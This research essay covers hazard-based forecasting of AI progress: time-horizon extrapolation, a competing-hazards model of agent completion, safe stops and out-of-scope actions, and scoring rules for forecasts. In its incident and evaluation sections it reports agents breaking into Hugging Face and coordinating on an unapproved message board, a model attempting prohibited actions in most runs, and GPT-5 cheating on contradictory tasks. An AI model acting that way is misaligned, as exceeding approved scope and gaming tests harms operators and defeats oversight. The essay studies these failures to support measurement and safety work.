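Timeline forecasts often extrapolate the 50% horizon. For example, *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and cites this as evidence that AGI could be about three years away. Much useful work needs far higher reliability than 50%, and at those levels the assumed shape of the hazard matters a great deal.

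If the 50% horizon is 12 hours in February 2026, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of 10 minutes. For agents to complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time, the 50% horizon would have to reach 69 hours. Under a Weibull curve with shape 0.6, the 99% horizon is 37 seconds, and the 50% horizon would have to reach about 1,160 hours. The table gives the dates when agents would meet the one-hour target under two doubling times, one of which is the long-run figure of 196 days that METR (2026) reported in January.

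| Shape | Doubling every 196 days | Growing tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Mid-2027 | Late 2026 |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | Second half of 2029 | Early 2028 |

Both rows give the same 50% horizon today and at every later date, yet they are four doublings apart. Better measurements of the 80% horizon would help rule out one of them, but wouldn't help choose between curves that also match at 80%. Ord reports that METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

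Human completion time is also a poor guide to how hard those short tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast of the 99% horizon that assumes one smooth formula has to cover this range, where difficulty is nearly flat.

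METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. Zhao's fits to the newer release give some reason to doubt this. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted 50% horizon rises from 241 to 664 minutes, but the curve also becomes flatter. As a result, the implied 80% horizon rises only from 42 to 68 minutes, and the implied 99% horizon falls from 44 seconds to 20. The 99% figures are extrapolations and the slope for the newer model is uncertain, so the fall may reflect the method rather than the models.

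Zhao's proof leaves the success curve unchanged, so it does not by itself move any of these dates. But it weakens the case for choosing a formula on the grounds that the formula describes a plausible way for agents to fail, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Such a mix could also include short tasks that the agent always fails. If these make up more than 1% of tasks at every length, the agent has no 99% horizon. Every formula above rules this out by assuming that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter.

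The mix of tasks also limits how much retrying can help, as it does for open mathematics problems. If an agent always fails the same 10% of tasks, a second attempt at them will fail too.

### Completion, safe stops and out-of-scope actions

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) treats a run as a series of attempts with three competing endings. The agent can complete the task within its limits, stop safely by reporting that it can't proceed or by handing over to a person, or take an action with an effect outside what its operator approved. If none of these happens, the agent tries again until it reaches the maximum number of attempts, called its budget.

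With constant hazards, the probability of an out-of-scope action within K attempts is the discrete version of the cumulative incidence formula:

F(K) = (e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

Here e is the chance per attempt of an out-of-scope action and h is the chance per attempt of any ending. Suppose an agent has ten attempts and never stops safely. If completion and out-of-scope action each have a hazard of 1% (e = 1%, h = 2%), the chance of an out-of-scope action is 9.1% (Bouke gives 9.2%). If each has a hazard of 10% (e = 10%, h = 20%), the chance is 44.6%. With unlimited attempts, it would be 50% in both cases because the two endings are equally likely. The results differ after ten attempts because most runs with the 1% hazards have not ended yet. A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the agent was allowed.

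Safe stops matter most when the task is impossible. On such a task, an agent with a 1% hazard of acting out of scope on each attempt has a 9.6% probability of doing so within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If it also has a 4% hazard of stopping safely on each attempt, these probabilities fall to 8.0% and 20%. A test limited to ten attempts would show little of this benefit.

The formula also gives the largest budget that keeps the probability below a chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, that budget is five attempts if each has a hazard of 1%, and zero if each has a hazard of 10%. This assumes that the hazards don't depend on the budget, which may be false if the agent knows how many attempts it has left.

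Bouke treats e as the product of two factors, the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and the chance that its environment lets the action take effect, so halving either one halves e. In an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke cites, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the environment prevented them in half of the runs with an attempt. If a test environment blocks every such action, evaluators will record no violations, however often the agent tries, unless they count the blocked attempts.

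### What incident reports and evaluations leave out

Bouke audited 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 to see whether they recorded enough data to estimate these hazards. Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, and only one in ordinary use. The other three came from training or evaluation systems that had reached public services. In 20 of the 22, the environment allowed an effect outside the approved scope.

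Six reports described tasks that the agent could not have completed within its limits, and nine gave too little information to tell. Thirteen described the agent carrying on instead of stopping, and five did not mention stopping. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried several times to abort the task, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. Counting only successful stops would give that agent a safe-stop hazard of zero despite those attempts.

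Bouke also compared unsolved and solved tasks using OpenAI's report on an evaluation during which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unapproved message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. This ratio compares tasks, so it doesn't measure the hazard per attempt. Agents presumably make more attempts at tasks they cannot finish, which gives them more chances to do something unapproved even if each attempt is no riskier.

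The evaluations were better suited to estimating hazards, because their designers control the conditions. Yet none of the 102 recorded everything necessary:

| What the evaluation recorded | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effects or broken task rules | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a full outcome of its own | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| Blocked attempts, at least partly | 23 |
| Step-by-step records released, at least partly | 26 |
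| Whether the agent knew its budget | 10 |
| Running out of budget separately from failure, at least partly | 20 |

Most of the gaps come from the questions evaluators were trying to answer. Those studying violations wanted one rate at a fixed limit, so they had little reason to separate deliberate stops from failures. Those studying whether agents know when to stop often left out violations. When evaluators count a run that exhausts its budget as a failure, readers can't tell how many runs were still going at each attempt, which is the denominator of every hazard. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute.

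*ImpossibleBench*, a test by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini with deliberately contradictory tasks, reports that GPT-5's cheating rate on one set fell from 54% to 9% when it could refer a task to a human. The published rates are consistent with either a higher safe-stop hazard or GPT-5 being less inclined to cheat when it had that option.

The audit also has weaknesses, because Bouke chose questions to suit the model and many of the judgments were difficult. A second, independent reader agreed about coordination between agents on 86% of the incidents, but about whether the task was feasible on only 55%. Even if every ambiguous answer went in the evaluations' favor, none of those that have step-by-step records would be complete, so the main finding doesn't depend on these disagreements.

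### Why many runs are not many independent tests

If each of N agents takes an out-of-scope action with probability F and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − F)^N. For 200 agents at 0.5% each, that is 63%. If the runs are dependent, the chance can be anywhere from 0.5%, when either all the agents take such an action or none do, to 100%, when exactly one agent does in every set of 200 runs.

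Copies of one model share the same flaws, and often the same instructions, tools and tasks. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. If runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, six runs on one task give about as much information on the model's average success rate as 1.4 runs on different tasks. Evaluators who want an average rate should therefore add tasks before runs, although they still need at least two runs per task to use Zhao's method. They should calculate confidence intervals with the task as the unit, as with other clustered data.

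Agents can also influence one another. Seven of Bouke's 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents shared an unintended channel. Sharing might simply pool the agents' attempts, so that N agents with K attempts each resemble one agent with NK attempts. It might also change the hazards, for example by spreading a working solution or a bad idea. Bouke proposes giving groups of agents the same total number of attempts and comparing those that can share findings against those that can't.

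### From test results to an incident rate

Bouke's proposed record has one row per attempt. Each row identifies the run, the task, the model and any group of agents the run belonged to. It also records whether the task was possible within the limits, how many attempts the agent had and whether it knew that number. The remaining fields are the attempt's outcome, whether an out-of-scope action took effect, whether the agent tried to stop and whether the system let it, and whether a monitor intervened. A run that uses up its budget counts as censored.

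These records give hazards under test conditions. To turn them into an incident rate, a developer also needs to log exposure in real use, meaning the number of runs, how many attempts each run is allowed, and how often users set impossible tasks. The developer also needs to know how often the real environment blocks out-of-scope actions.

In the hypothetical example below, each run has up to 50 attempts.

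| | Possible tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real runs | 95% | 5% |
| Completion, per attempt | 20% | 0% |
| Safe stop, per attempt | 1% | 5% |
| Out-of-scope attempt, per attempt | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Chance of an out-of-scope effect per run, nothing blocked | 0.048% | 8.6% |
| The same, with nine in ten blocked | 0.0048% | 0.92% |

With the blocking in place, a million real runs would produce about 500 out-of-scope effects, about 90% of them from the 5% of runs with impossible tasks. A benchmark of only impossible tasks, with nothing blocked, would produce 86,000 per million runs (8.6%). That is about 170 times the real rate, even though the agent behaves identically in both settings.

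A benchmark can also easily underestimate the rate. One with the same blocking but only tasks that can be completed would give 48 per million, about a tenth of the real rate. Developers who log only completed tasks and successful violations could not correct either figure, because they would not know how often users request impossible tasks or how many attempts their safeguards stopped.

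## Checking a hazard forecast before the event happens

Most AI milestones that forecasters care about haven't happened yet, so there is no actual date to compare with the predicted one. But a hazard forecast also gives the probability that each year will pass without the event, and anyone can score that prediction when the year ends.

### A score for pending events

A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The log score is proper. It is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened:

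- If the event happened at time t, the score is ln f(t) = ln h(t) − H(t), where f(t) = h(t)S(t) is the probability density at t.
- If the event is still pending at time c, the score is ln S(c) = −H(c).

The scores are the logarithms of the likelihood contributions for solved and open problems, and higher scores are better. Chen shows that when time is measured in whole years, the total is the sum of the scores for a series of yes/no forecasts, one for each year. If p is the forecast probability that the event happens in a particular year, given that it has not happened earlier, then a year without the event adds ln(1 − p) to the total and the year of the event adds ln p.

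For a single year, if the true chance of the event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p = q, so overstating or understating the chance lowers the expected score. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove the general case in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, assuming that censoring is independent of the event.

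Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give a method that works for other scores too, which is to censor the forecast in the same way as the data and then score it. For a milestone still pending at the end of 2026, this merges all later dates into one outcome, "not yet". Two forecasters who assign the same probabilities to every year through 2026 therefore get the same score, even if one expects the milestone in 2030 and the other expects it never to happen.

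### Measures that can reward a wrong forecast

Many common survival measures are not proper. The most popular is the concordance index, or C-index, which measures only how well a model ranks cases in the right order. In Chen's example, device A fails after 2 days, device B fails after 10, and device C is still working when last observed at 6. A failed first, but we can't tell whether C outlasted B, so the index uses only the pairs A–B and A–C.

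The C-index measures how well a forecast ranks events by when they happen, so multiplying every predicted wait by ten doesn't change it. A forecaster who put AI milestones in the right order but decades too late would get a perfect score. Yet the C-index is the main measure in over 80% of survival analysis papers, according to a review cited in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026).

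Rindt and colleagues constructed false forecasts that scored better than the true distribution on several of these measures. On a time-dependent version of the C-index, the true distribution scored 0.541 and a false forecast scored 0.749. On the log score, the true distribution did better, with −1.4 against −11.0 for the false forecast.

Another measure they tested, the survival-CRPS, compares the forecast's whole probability curve with the outcome. If all records stop on the same known date, such as a question's closing date in 2030, a forecaster gets the best expected score by claiming that the event is certain by then, even when it isn't. Jonkers and colleagues fix this by ending the comparison on the closing date.

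The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It is proper for a yes/no question whose deadline has passed. If some records are censored, meaning they stop before the deadline, the scorer has to reweight the rest. Rindt and colleagues show that the usual weights can favor a false forecast when some kinds of cases are more likely to be censored than others. Jonkers and colleagues found that scores that fill in the missing outcomes from each forecaster's own forecast can also rank a wrong forecast above the true one.

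Measures of calibration compare forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. Dening and colleagues compared ten methods on 49 datasets and found that heavy censoring makes forecasts look better calibrated than they are. A list of AI milestones that are nearly all pending would be an extreme case of heavy censoring.

### How little an empty stretch shows

Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 2% chance each year and another gives it 20%. The chance of three years passing without the milestone is 0.98³, or 94.1%, under the first forecast and 0.8³, or 51.2%, under the second. If that happens, the evidence favors the first forecast by only 1.84 to 1.

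An arrival is much stronger evidence than a year without one. If the milestone arrives in the fourth year, an outcome the first forecaster gave a 1.9% chance and the second gave 10.2%, the evidence favors the second by 5.4 to 1, even counting the three empty years.

Each year without the milestone multiplies the likelihood ratio favoring a 2% annual hazard over a 20% one by 0.98/0.80, or 1.225. Reaching 20 to 1 therefore takes ln 20 / ln 1.225 = 14.8, or 15 milestone-years without an arrival, which could be one milestone tracked for 15 years or five independent milestones tracked for three. If 2% is right, there is still a 26% chance that at least one milestone arrives in that time and lowers the ratio. Allowing for arrivals, reaching 20 to 1 in favor of the correct forecast takes roughly 20 milestone-years on average if 2% is right, and 10 if 20% is right.

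Similar forecasts are far harder to separate. For 2% against 4%, reaching 20 to 1 takes 146 empty milestone-years.

Shared shocks make all of these numbers worse. Suppose the 20% forecaster thinks that each year has a 25% chance of a breakthrough, and that each milestone has a 65% chance of arriving with the breakthrough and a 5% chance without it, which still averages 20%. If we watch 15 milestones for one year, the chance that none arrives is 35% under this forecast, compared with 3.5% if the milestones were independent. If none arrives, the evidence favors an independent 2% forecast over this one by only 2.1 to 1, instead of 21 to 1. That is less evidence than four independent milestone-years with no arrivals would give.

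Watching five milestones for three years would give a ratio of 3.8 to 1, because a breakthrough could happen in any of the three years. Adding years therefore helps more in checking the forecast than adding milestones within the same year.

### Getting more evidence each year

The main way to check a hazard forecast early is to forecast many smaller milestones that should arrive before the large one. For example, by November 2026 nobody could yet check the AI Futures Project's August forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, but METR had estimated a speedup to which the project had given less than a 4% chance. If METR's estimate is right, the odds on a rival model that had given that speedup a 40% chance would have risen at least tenfold relative to the project's model.

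Forecasts of many small milestones are becoming cheaper to collect. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on one benchmark in July.

Smaller milestones are evidence about the large one only if they are connected to it, and forecasters should explain the connection before the results arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmark results are weak evidence about the large milestone.

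For a second check, the forecaster adds up the probabilities for all pending milestones at the start of each year, then compares the total with the number that arrived by the end. Twenty milestones at 20% each should produce about four arrivals. If the milestones are independent, the chance of nine or more arrivals is 1%. Under the shared-breakthrough model above, it is 25%, so a surprising count may mean the forecaster ignored shared shocks rather than got the average hazard wrong.

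A third check is to test the model on a later period than the one used to estimate it, as Duffie and colleagues did with corporate defaults. Splitting the cases at random is easier but can hide a change in conditions. A model estimated on a random half of the mathematics problems solved in 2026 will already reflect that year's surge, so it will appear to predict the other half. A model estimated on data up to the end of 2025 would not have predicted the surge, and testing it on 2026 would reveal that.

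Checking a hazard forecast before the event happens requires a fixed copy of the forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared growth in METR's 80% time horizon with the authors' predictions from April 2025. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their model, but 0.66 times as fast as on their published graph, which contained an error. The same growth can therefore make the forecast look accurate or much too fast, depending on which version is used.

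The last check is whether revisions drift in one direction. If forecasters can predict their own next revision, they should make it now. This test works better on the hazard for a fixed future year than on a median date, because the median gets later whenever a year passes without the event.

In early 2025, Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one seen since 2024, because it was unclear whether the faster progress would last. It did, and Todd had corrected for it by the end of the year. Forecasts can start to drift this way, because a forecaster who keeps moving only halfway to a trend that lasts will keep revising in the same direction.

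The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to rate the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. One rise could reflect news, but several more in a row would suggest that the panel is reacting to news too slowly.

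### What recent forecasts got wrong

The table compares forecasts with results from 2025 and 2026. The benchmarks test hacking (Cybench), computer use (OSWorld), hard mathematics with known answers (FrontierMath) and programming (SWE-bench Verified).

| Measure | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
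| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025, in *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026, experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Forecasting Research Institute |
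| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026, superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Todd |

Forecasters clearly underestimated revenue, but their record on benchmarks was mixed. The AI Digest survey is the fairest test because all its questions closed at the end of 2025. Todd's review appeared in October 2026, when many of the forecasts still had months or years to run. Progress could already have passed a December forecast by then, but a shortfall could rarely be confirmed before the deadline, so early reviews tend to make forecasters look too cautious. Some of the misses are too large for this bias to explain.

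The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. For three of them, the median forecast probability of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, while the expected number of rises under these forecasts was 1.55. If the three were independent, the chance that all would rise was 12%, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

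OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, in April 2025, and the survey left that question unscored. A censored score would include it by using the forecast only up to that date. If the hazard was constant, the forecast of 40% for the year implies about an 86% chance of no rise by mid-April, so the question adds ln 0.86 to the log score. This assumes that OpenAI didn't drop the area because a rise was close.

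*AI 2027* forecast faster progress overall than has occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At a steady 65%, an event that the scenario places 24 months after its start would happen after 37 months.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts may not carry over to longer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute can't tell how short-term accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years until its 2030 questions resolve.

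### The Millennium Prize miss

The largest error concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054. In September 2026, Scientific American reported that an OpenAI model had solved one of the seven, the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

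Other forecasts were closer but still too late. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027. That forecast will almost certainly outscore the experts' 10%, even though the proof came in 2026. If the question had used the date of the proof, the experts would have outscored Mayland by 5 to 1.

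Yearly hazards would not have exposed the AI researchers' error any sooner, because until the proof arrived, each month without one slightly favored the forecasts that turned out to be most wrong. The researchers' median of 2054 implies a constant hazard of about 2.3% a year, or a 4% chance of a proof by September 2026.

Forecasting when a benchmark score will pass a threshold, instead of the score on a fixed date, can allow an earlier check. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast has no official result until December 2026, but a forecast of when the score would pass 32% would have had one a year earlier. If the median date was the end of 2026 and the hazard was constant, the chance of passing 32% by the end of 2025 was only 17%.

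Scores on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro also rose faster than forecast, reaching 53% by the end of 2025, when Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. The chance of both early crossings would be 3% if they were independent, but they were not. Still, these results were a good reason to raise the hazard for mathematical milestones nine months before the Navier-Stokes proof. This early evidence came from setting smaller milestones with dates. Yearly probabilities for each threshold would have worked as well as hazards.

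### Questions to ask about a hazard forecast

- What exactly is the event, and who decides that it has happened? A proof and its official acceptance can be years apart.
- Which clock does the hazard use, and when does it start? If the clock is computing power, the forecast also needs a prediction of how fast computing power will grow.
- If the forecast is an incident rate, what is the exposure and who measured it?
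- Which competing events could come first, and does the stated probability assume that they won't?
- Where does the rate come from? If it comes from past events, ask how many there were and whether they shared a cause. If it comes from judgment, ask for the range the forecaster considers reasonable.
- What result, by what date, would count against the forecast? A useful answer names smaller milestones and says how many arrivals next year would make the forecaster double or halve the hazard.
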